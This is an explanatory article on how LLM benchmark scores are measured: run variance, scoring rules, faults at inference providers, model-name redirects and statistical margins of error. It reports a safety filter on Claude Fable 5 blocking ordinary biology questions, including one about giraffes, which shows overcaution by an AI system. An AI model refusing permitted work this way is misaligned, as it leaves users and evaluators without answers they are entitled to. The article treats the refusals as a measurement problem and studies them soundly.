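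For a single run, the variance per question is 1/4 at both temperatures. At temperature 1, the questions contribute 1/12 and the answers contribute 1/6, and averaging four runs would halve the total by reducing the answers' share. At temperature 0, all of the variance comes from the questions, so extra runs don't reduce it.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's other example, x, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the model averages 66.7%. At temperature 0 it gets every question with x above 1/2 right, which raises its score to 75%. Var(x) rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

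Both examples are simplified. Real servers aren't perfectly consistent at temperature 0, and temperature's effect on the final letter is harder to predict with long reasoning. The argument also depends on treating the questions as a sample. Someone comparing two prompts on a fixed set of questions can reasonably use temperature 0, as Hua and colleagues did. For a general score, it is better to keep the provider's default and repeat the run.

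### Four scores from the same answers

Repeated answers bring a new problem, because there are several ways to turn them into one score. Here are five invented questions with five answers each:

| Right option | Answers | Share right | Most common answer right? | Right at least once? | Right every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B, B, B, B, B | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | D, D, A, D, D | 80% | Yes | Yes | No |
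| A | A, C, A, B, D | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | B, C, B, B, B | 20% | No | Yes | No |
| D | A, A, B, A, A | 0% | No | No | No |
| **Score** | | **48%** | **60%** | **80%** | **20%** |

A single run estimates average accuracy, which is 48% here. Taking a vote gives 60%, partly because A wins on the third row with only two of the five answers. Developers often write "pass@5" for getting a question right at least once in five attempts, and some use "pass^5" for getting it right every time.

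Counting a question as correct if any of several attempts is right is a poor way to score multiple-choice tests. On a four-option question, random guessing has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being right at least once in four attempts. This scoring makes more sense for tasks where a user can recognise a correct result, such as a program that passes its tests.

Meincke and colleagues set three standards for their 100 attempts. A question counted as passed if the model got it right at least 51 times, at least 90 times or all 100 times. These were the results with the standard GPQA prompt, in points above the 25% chance level:

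| Right answers needed | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | +21.7 | +14.1 |
| 90 of 100 | +11.1 | +7.6 |
| 100 of 100 | +5.1 | +4.5 |

GPT-4o scores about 47% or about 30%, depending on the standard. The team concluded that neither model did significantly better than random guessing when it had to be right every time.

The 25% baseline makes the models look worse than they were, because it assumes a guesser who picks one letter per question and repeats it every time. Someone who guesses afresh each time has practically no chance of being right at least 51 times out of 100. A model at temperature 0 may well repeat a blind guess, so the fair baseline is between 0% and 25%.

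In the same data, averages hid large differences on individual questions. Switching between a polite prompt and a commanding one moved GPT-4o's success rate by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, but the share of questions it passed did not differ significantly between the two prompts under any of the three standards. Those two shifts were the largest of 198 differences, and attempts made under the same server load may not be fully independent, but shifts of that size are hard to attribute to chance.

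These GPT-4o models date from 2024 and did not use reasoning. Newer models answer much more consistently, but *Humanity's First Exam*, released by Google researchers in November 2026, still found a wide gap between how often models are right at least once and how often they are right every time. The strict measure requires a model to answer all four related prompts in a group correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. All five scored 100% on the at-least-once measure but averaged 85.8% on the strict one.

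*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% of single answers right and 92.4% of groups passed. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the groups, since 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70. Its mistakes must therefore cluster on certain prompts. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the groups, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

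The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because its creators kept only starting prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, well below the best models.

Comparing one model's most common answer over many attempts with another's single answer can reverse a ranking. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, its launch table showed the model scoring 90.0% on MMLU and OpenAI's GPT-4 scoring 86.4%. For Gemini, Google had drawn 32 step-by-step answers per question and taken the most common one when enough of them agreed. GPT-4's score came from a single answer after five worked examples. Google's technical report also compared the two models under the same settings. Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 answers per question, but trailed by 83.7% to 86.4% with a single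 answer after five examples.

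## Getting access to the model in its first days

Repeating a benchmark can't correct errors caused by a faulty connection to the model. If the provider cuts off long replies, it will probably do so in every run, so the average will be stable but too low. These faults are most common just after a release, when people most want a score.

### The layers between evaluator and model

A request can pass through five layers. The evaluator's program passes the prompt and settings to a client library, which formats them for the API. The library may send the request to an aggregator, a service such as OpenRouter that offers many companies' models through one account. The aggregator forwards it to a provider, which runs the model on hardware it chooses, using inference software, also called an inference engine.

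The developer of a closed model usually serves it too, so access involves few intermediaries. An open model can have dozens of providers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers they tracked offered DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. They argue that a model's name doesn't identify what a user gets, because length limits, speed and error handling differ between providers and change over time. They did not test whether the answers were equally good across providers.

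*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested how the choice of inference engine affects benchmark results. Changing only the engine often moved accuracy by several points, especially for reasoning models. The models still ranked in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, because most of their scores were far apart. As with prompt templates, a change of engine is most likely to alter the ranking when two models have similar scores.

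New open models are especially easy to serve badly. The programmer Simon Willison writes that developers tend to publish the weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave other providers to convert them. Bugs then get fixed over the following weeks. ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond through Amazon's Bedrock service than through the leading provider, and that higher accuracies appeared later.

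### Epoch AI's provider experiment

Epoch AI measured how the choice of provider affected the scores of five open models: gpt-oss-120b (at all three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 Instruct. It ran each on GPQA Diamond four times per provider and kept everything else the same. The software retried a failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed. OpenRouter paid for the requests on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control and published the data.

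The provider affected every model's score, though by varying amounts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives figures from Epoch AI's chart of GLM-4.6 on 15 providers. The model scored around 80% on Together and on Fireworks' own API, but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

Epoch AI found several causes:

| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Provider rejected requests for exceeding its rate limit | Six providers, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
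| Reply was empty or stopped early, below the output limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| Output limit was lower than advertised | Three providers |
| Reply took longer than the ten minutes allowed | A few replies |
| Model repeated part of its reply until it hit the limit | Rare |
| Reasoning-effort setting never reached the model | gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter |

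Much of the gap between Mancer's score for GLM-4.6, which was below 40%, and Together's comes from marking failed requests as wrong, so the scores don't show that Mancer's copy was half as capable. An evaluator who saw hundreds of errors would probably investigate. The reasoning-effort fault is harder to notice because it produces no error. The model scored the same at all three levels, so someone who tested only "high" would have published a plausible score with the wrong label.

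How requests reach a provider matters as well as which provider is used. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI called it directly, but rejected requests and returned broken replies when the calls went through OpenRouter.

Epoch AI also found that providers were noticeably worse at serving newer models, such as GLM-4.6, than established ones, such as Qwen3. That fits the history of gpt-oss, but reply length may explain part of the difference. The Qwen3 version Epoch AI tested answers without a separate thinking phase, so its replies were shorter and less likely to be cut off by output limits and timeouts.

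The problem still appears in more recent tests. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began comparing providers with a reference copy of each model, which it runs itself from the official weights. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the GLM-5.2 providers with the tightest output limits scored at most half as much as the reference, while most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched it. Artificial Analysis chose questions that separate good providers from bad ones, so the gaps on a full test may be smaller. Older models can have the problem too. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old, still produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same effort setting.

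OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* page now uses the benchmark as a health check, because a sudden drop usually means something in the connection has broken. In its snapshot of 20 November 2026, two of the 150 entries scored below chance, one at 10.3%. Both averaged more than 11,000 tokens per reply, so their answers were probably lost before scoring.

### Counting failed calls

OpenRouter's table includes only successful runs, while Epoch AI's experiment counted errors as failures. Counting errors helps people choose a reliable provider, but excluding them is better for measuring the model itself, since a busy server can cause errors unrelated to the model's ability.

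Suppose an evaluator sends 198 questions, loses 12 replies to errors and gets 160 right answers out of the other 186:

| Assumption about the 12 lost replies | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 160/198 | 80.8% |
| Dropped from the test | 160/186 | 86.0% |
| Half would have been right | 166/198 | 83.8% |
| All would have been right | 172/198 | 86.9% |

Dropping the errors, like dropping replies that the software can't read, inflates the score if the lost questions were harder than the rest. If the model would have got only half of the 12 lost questions right, for example, dropping them overstates its score by 2.2 points. The lost questions often are harder, because long replies fail more often and models tend to write more on questions that are hard for them. *Benchmark best practice*, a guide from the developer of the Kimi models, explains that a long answer can take minutes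 and that firewalls and other network equipment may close a connection that carries no data during that time. It tells evaluators to stream replies, receiving them piece by piece as the model writes them.

The best remedy is to rerun the questions lost to errors. Before reporting a score on its public benchmarking site, Epoch AI makes sure that no such errors remain, except in what it calls pathological cases.

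Retrying works well for rate limits and dropped connections, but it is risky when a reply reaches an output limit. Software that repeats the question until a reply fits keeps only the model's shorter attempts, which may not be typical. Raising the limit before retrying is safer. A model that uses the full length its developer allows and still gives no answer should score 0 on that question.

### Names that point to a different model

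Developers often release a model first as a preview, a version they can change or withdraw at short notice. Google (2026) announced on 26 February that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, 11 days later. A developer in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) pointed out that Google's documentation promised at least two weeks' notice.

The old model name for Gemini 3 Pro kept working after the shutdown, but it pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A script that had tested Gemini 3 Pro in February would have tested the newer model in late March without producing an error.

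A finished model can disappear in the same way. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Names ending in "latest" are even less reliable, because Google designed them to switch to newer models. The name "gemini-flash-latest" switched to a new model in January and again in May.

The system offered under a model's name can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, then released it again with a new filter that sends more programming requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, with nearly all of the loss in debugging tasks. On APEX-Agents, which covers other professional work, the score went from 43.6% to 43.3%.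 A filter that catches debugging requests would explain this pattern better than a weaker model would.

### Refusals on science questions

Safety filters can affect GPQA Diamond results because the benchmark includes biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because biological knowledge could also help someone make a weapon.

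This is why Vals AI's two GPQA Diamond scores for the model were so far apart. Fable 5 ranked second at 93.18% and 94th at 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The gap is about 75 questions, which Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The older model therefore supplied about four in ten of the correct answers in the higher score.

Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows about science. Leaving out the refused questions would not solve this, because physics would then make up too much of the test. An evaluator can report both scores, along with the number of refusals in each subject.

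A small test was enough to expose the problem. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, someone put 120 MMLU questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 of 60 |

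Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so neither the questions nor the software was at fault. The exact block rates are uncertain because the test used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample. But all 15 biology questions were blocked, so the rate for biology is almost certainly high. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

The rates were also temporary. On 7 August Anthropic changed the filter, and it says the change cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85%. A GPQA Diamond score for "Claude Fable 5" could therefore differ widely between June and late August without any change in the model. Vals AI still found frequent refusals on questions related to biology and computer security when it tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

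### The API and the consumer product

Fable 5's API and chatbot handled blocked questions differently, so an API score may not apply to the chatbot, though people often read it that way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the API returned a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on a fallback, while Anthropic's apps automatically passed the question to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log.

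That rule didn't hold in the 120-question test, which ran through Claude Code. Blocked questions returned errors instead of answers from Opus 4.8. Evaluators have to check what happens in the exact tool and version they use.

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about voting. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting, Anthropic objected that part of the study used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared API and web answers internally and found them similar. Publishing that comparison with the results would have let readers judge the objection.

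A consumer app may add its own instructions or search the web, and a search could turn up the answers to a public test like GPQA Diamond. An API score is therefore best described as the model's score through that API. To support a claim about the app, a tester would need to type at least a few dozen questions into it.

### Checks before a full run

A trial with a few questions catches the worst faults. It can reuse the questions from outside Diamond that test answer extraction, as long as they include biology and chemistry. The evaluator should check that each reply ended normally and came from the intended model. Twenty calls will reveal a filter that blocks most biology questions, but a fault that affects one call in 20 has only a 64% chance of showing up (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 60 calls, the chance is 95%.

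For an open model, the next step is to run the same questions through the developer's own API. Reply length is a useful clue, because Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring providers of two models produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference. The developer's default settings also need checking. Kimi recommends an output limit of 96,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, but the default for its K2.6 model is 32,768.

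Kimi also tells evaluators to use its official API because some other APIs are less accurate. The company sells access to that API, so it has an interest in saying this, but results from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis support the advice. Evaluators with private questions may still have good reason to use another provider. *How far behind are open models* says that several of them use outside providers that promise not to keep data, and warns that poor service from these providers may make open models look further behind than they are. Data retention is also a concern with closed models. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

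The evaluator should then try to reproduce a known score for an older model through the same library, aggregator and provider. Both results use the same questions, so if the set-ups match, the scores should differ only because the model's answers vary between runs. In the earlier example, the model scores 90% and gets a different mark on 12 of the 198 questions between two runs, so the standard deviation of a single run is √(0.030/198), or 1.2 points. One run should usually be within about 2.5 points of a score averaged over many runs, and a larger gap suggests a fault or a difference in the set-up.

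The known score needs to come with its settings. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs and could not determine why. Such gaps seem unusual, but Epoch AI's test for comparing its scores with developers' could miss a fairly large one. With a standard error of three points, as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference of almost six points would not be statistically significant.

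Reproducing an older model's score checks the parts of the evaluation pipeline that both models share. It can't reveal a bug in how the provider serves the new model, so it doesn't replace comparing the provider's results with those from the developer's API.

During the full run, the software should save these details for every call:

- the model name in the request and the name in the reply, if the API returns one
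- the date and time, the provider and any aggregator
- the settings, the number of tokens in the reply and the reason it ended
- every error, retry and refusal, and any other model that answered instead

Some changes cannot be detected from the replies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes hidden safeguards that Anthropic first used to make Fable 5 less effective at developing frontier models. Anthropic expected them to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, so they are unlikely to have changed a GPQA score. It later replaced them with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 and had the API return a reason for each refusal. The evaluator's software can save that reason with the reply.

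## Calculating the margin of error

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test, even when the provider is reliable and the software marks every reply correctly. A margin of error measures that part of the uncertainty, and anyone can calculate it from the percentage score and the number of questions. But only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, according to a survey that Arawjo cites in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

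### The standard error of one score

Let p be the share of questions that a model would get right if it took every question of this kind that anyone could write. Its mark on a randomly chosen question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the average mark is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it, so:

variance of one mark = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

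The variances of independent marks add up, so the total over n questions has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or 2.5 points. An average of many marks roughly follows a bell curve, so the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of its expected value about 95% of the time. The usual 95% interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 80% to 90%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions.

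On a 198-question test, the standard error is 3.6 points for a score of 50% and 1.5 points for a score of 95%. Epoch AI's published standard errors for GPQA Diamond mostly fall between those values, at about 2 to 3.2 points.

### What the interval covers

If someone drew many sets of 198 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain p. The interval therefore estimates the model's accuracy on other questions of the same kind. GPQA Diamond represents a narrow kind of question because its creators selected the questions so strictly.

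*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider pool of similar questions). The usual confidence interval suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST, which analysed 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond and two other tests, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

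Many published margins cover only the variation between repeated runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists Vals AI and the creators of several benchmarks as reporting such margins. OpenAI also reports them in its GPT-5 system card, where it acknowledges that they may be too narrow. If a score of 85% on 198 questions has a margin of ±1 point, the margin probably covers only this variation, since the usual formula gives ±5 points.

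The formula also leaves out the prompt template, the provider, wrong answer keys and contamination. These shift the score, and the interval shifts with it. Contamination can make a result look more precise, because raising a score from 85% to 95% shrinks its standard error.

### Short tests and scores near 100%

Since p is unknown, the usual interval uses the observed score instead. It also treats the average score as following a bell curve, an approximation that is much more accurate with thousands of questions than with 50. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

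The formula fails worst for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 50 questions on a test correctly, the calculated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. On a test of that length, any other score above about 93% gives an upper limit above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. To see how they work, suppose models A and B answer the same 50 questions. A gets 44 right (88%) and B gets 40 (80%).

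The Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p itself. If s is the observed score and z is 1.96, this condition is (s − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n. Solving it for p gives:

limits = [s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval for A is (0.918 ± 0.098) / 1.077, or 76% to 94%. For B, it is 67% to 89%. The usual formula gives 79% to 97% for A and 69% to 91% for B. The Wilson intervals extend lower because the standard error is larger when p is closer to 50%, so a lucky result from a weaker model is more plausible than the usual formula implies.

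The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the answers. With S right answers out of n, the updated distribution for p is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and its middle 95% is the interval. For A, Beta(45, 7) gives an interval of 76.1% to 94.3%, which differs from Wilson's by about a tenth of a point. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 45, 7) returns the lower limit.

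The Wilson and Bayesian methods both give sensible intervals for a perfect score. For 50 out of 50, the Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100% and the Bayesian interval is 93.0% to 99.95%. A model with a perfect score on a short exam, such as a section of the LSAT, could therefore still have a true error rate of several percent.

The choice of formula matters less with 198 questions. For a score of 85%, the Wilson interval is 79.4% to 89.3%, compared with 80.0% to 90.0% from the usual formula. Miller considers the usual formula adequate for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues reply that it is hard to say how many is enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on long tests. Their argument seems right for a single run. With several answers per question, the standard error still has to be calculated from each question's average score.

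### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two intervals can overlap even when the gap between the scores is significant, so the overlap between the Wilson intervals for A and B, from 76% to 89%, doesn't show that the models are tied. A better test is to calculate the uncertainty of the gap itself. If A and B had answered different questions, their standard errors of 4.6 and 5.7 points would combine to √(4.6² + 5.7²), or 7.3 points, and the gap would be 8 points plus or minus 14.

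They actually answered the same questions, and their marks line up like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 38 | 6 |
| **A wrong** | 2 | 4 |

The 42 questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't favour either model. Of the other eight, A won six and B won two. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any of those eight, and the chance of A winning six or more would be (28 + 8 + 1) / 256, or 14.5%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in B's favour gives p = 0.29. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, a standard paired comparison. Equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided 29% of the time, so this result is not a good reason to call A the better one.

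The test also doesn't show that the models are equal. If we start with no opinion about how often A wins the questions on which the two models differ, then after a six-to-two split there is about a 91% chance that A wins more than half of them. This assumes that huge differences between the models are as likely as small ones. For two frontier models released in the same month, it would be reasonable to assume that small differences are more likely, which would bring the figure closer to 50%.

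The exact test tends to give p-values that are too high when a benchmark has few questions. Arawjo compared methods in simulations with fewer than 100 questions and recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here it gives p = 0.18. For the size of the gap, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one question to each of the two groups that only one model answered correctly, then applies the usual paired formula. The resulting interval is −4 to +19 points. In the simulations, this method had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

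Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap on tests this short. The bootstrap draws new sets of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. For paired right-or-wrong marks, none of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage even with 100 questions. The bootstrap does better on longer tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) simulated tests of 500 questions and found that the bootstrap's false-positive rate was within a percentage point of the intended 5%.

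*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) follows most of this advice. It used 1,273 questions, enough for the bootstrap to be reliable. It reports a Wilson interval for each score and a paired bootstrap interval for each gap, and it documented its main statistical methods before the original data collection.

The exact test also allows a quick check on published scores. In a single run, a lead of five questions or fewer (2.5 points on GPQA Diamond) can never be significant at p < 0.05, whichever questions each model answers correctly. Five wins and no losses give p = 0.06, while six wins and no losses give p = 0.03.

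### Why pairing usually helps

The variance of a gap depends on how often the two models succeed and fail together:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Most models tend to miss the same questions, so the covariance is positive and pairing reduces the variance. In the example, the marks of A and B have a correlation of 0.43, so pairing lowers the standard error of the gap from 7.3 points to 5.5. An exact test that treats the two sets of answers as coming from different questions gives p = 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the paired test.

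When two models have similar scores, comparing their marks question by question (pairing) multiplies the number of questions needed by about 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their marks. In 40 comparisons between small open models, Kotawala found that an unpaired formula typically gave 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Between models in adjacent places in the top ten of an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, the correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

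A paired test needs each model's results on individual questions, which release-day tables don't include. Using more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, so the latter can be used as an approximation. The formula gives the same result when two models have similar scores and their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5.

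By this rule, two models that score about 85% on GPQA Diamond need to be about 5 points apart for the gap to be significant, and two that score about 95% need to be about 3 points apart. The actual threshold differs from pair to pair. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared ways of prompting small models on 150 questions, and the paired standard errors ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. It removes much of the variance that comes from question difficulty, and most of what remains tends to come from differences in the models' answers from run to run, which averaging reduces. For models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points with neither method, 8 points with either one alone, and typically 2 to 4 points with both.

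### Questions that share a source

The calculations so far assume that each question is independent of the others. Ten questions about the same passage are not, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding up the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same group, or cluster:

clustered variance = simple variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

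Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two questions from the same cluster, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If questions in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
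|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (maths) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On DROP, ignoring the clusters makes the margin of error three times too small. On RACE-H it makes little difference.

A simpler formula helps with planning. If each source supplies m questions, and marks on questions from the same source have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). Suppose the 50 questions in the example came from ten textbook chapters, five from each, with a correlation of 0.3. A's standard error would grow by a factor of √2.2, or about 1.48, from 4.6 to 6.8 points. The 50 questions would give about as much precision as 23 independent ones.

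In November 2026, Qiu tested this kind of planning in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which generates school maths problems by changing the details in a set of templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much a small model's score varied:

| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Usual 95% intervals containing the true value |
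|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the scores varied more than three times as much in the last row as in the first.

Templates explained about three-quarters of the variation between problems. By the simple formula, 100 problems made from ten templates, with ten variants each, give about as much information as 13 independent problems. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the repository explained only 3% or 4% of the variation. Taking 40 tasks from just two repositories raised the standard deviation by about a quarter.

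A test with very few sources can't show how much sources differ. When Qiu resampled whole templates or repositories from the finished test to correct the intervals, coverage was only 85% with ten templates and 0% with a single repository. Estimating the correlation from earlier results and widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few sources.

Neither benchmark is multiple choice, so the size of the effect may differ on multiple-choice tests, but the formula applies to any test. Someone who has a language model write ten versions of each of ten questions should report that the resulting 100 questions came from ten originals.

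It is less clear whether to treat subjects as clusters. Kotawala did so for the top ten models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard. The full benchmark of 12,032 questions was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models when subjects were ignored, and six when the 14 subjects were treated as clusters. One pair was 6.6 points apart, but the lead came largely from particular subjects, so clustering raised the estimated number of questions needed to detect it from 432 to 13,621.

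The clustered margin of error is appropriate for claims about subjects that aren't on the test, but too large for claims about the same mix of subjects. Qiu found that intervals on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, contained the true value only 58% of the time when the mix of topics and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, but 99% of the time when it stayed fixed. Comparing models on GPQA Diamond therefore doesn't require treating physics, chemistry and biology as clusters unless the conclusion is meant to cover other sciences.

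### How many questions a gap needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many questions it would take to detect a given gap. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of finding a real gap of that size and a 5% chance of finding one between equal models. To count as significant, the measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. If V is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on one question, and δ is the gap:

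n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Miller works through an example with a gap of 3 points. Difficulty is spread evenly, as in the earlier example of repeated runs, so each model's chance of success has a variance of 1/12. The two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 1/24 and V is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24, or 1/12. Detecting the gap then takes 727 questions. Miller gives V as 1/9 and the number of questions as 969, but those figures would require a correlation of 1/3.

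This example assumes that the evaluator knows each model's exact chance of answering each question correctly. In practice, a model's answers vary, so each model adds to V 1/6 divided by the number of answers it gives per question. With one answer per question, V rises to 5/12 and the number of questions needed rises to 3,634. With ten answers per question, the evaluator needs 1,018 questions.

For a benchmark of fixed size, the same formula gives the minimum detectable difference:

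δ = 2.8 × √(V / n)

Under Miller's assumptions, this is 12.9 points for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with one answer per question, and 6.8 points with ten. Even more answers per question could not bring it below 5.7 points. Miller's published figures, 13.2 and 7.5 points, contain the same error, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats them.

An even spread of difficulty is a pessimistic assumption for strong models. For single right-or-wrong marks, V can be calculated directly from the two scores and the correlation between the marks:

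V = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives:

| Average of the two scores | Questions needed to detect a 3-point gap | Minimum detectable difference on 198 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,114 | 7.1 points |
| 95% | 430 | 4.5 points |

One run of GPQA Diamond is thus too short to reliably detect a 3-point gap, even between the best models.

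For models A and B, V is 0.154. If the true gap is 8 points, the evaluator would need about 189 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 questions, the evaluator could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 15 or 16 points.

A gap can also pass a significance test on a benchmark that is too small to detect it reliably. In Kotawala's example, two small models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The usual version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049, just under the 0.05 threshold, but the exact version gave p = 0.054. Detecting a gap that small 80% of the time would take about twice as many questions.

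Kotawala also found that common sample-size calculators are easy to misuse. Three of the five tools and formulas compared give the number of questions for each of two separate groups. Multiplying this number by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing gives only half the correct figure. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the required 1,028.

### Comparing many models

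Readers can use a leaderboard to compare every model with every other, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing each of the six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive 19% of the time.

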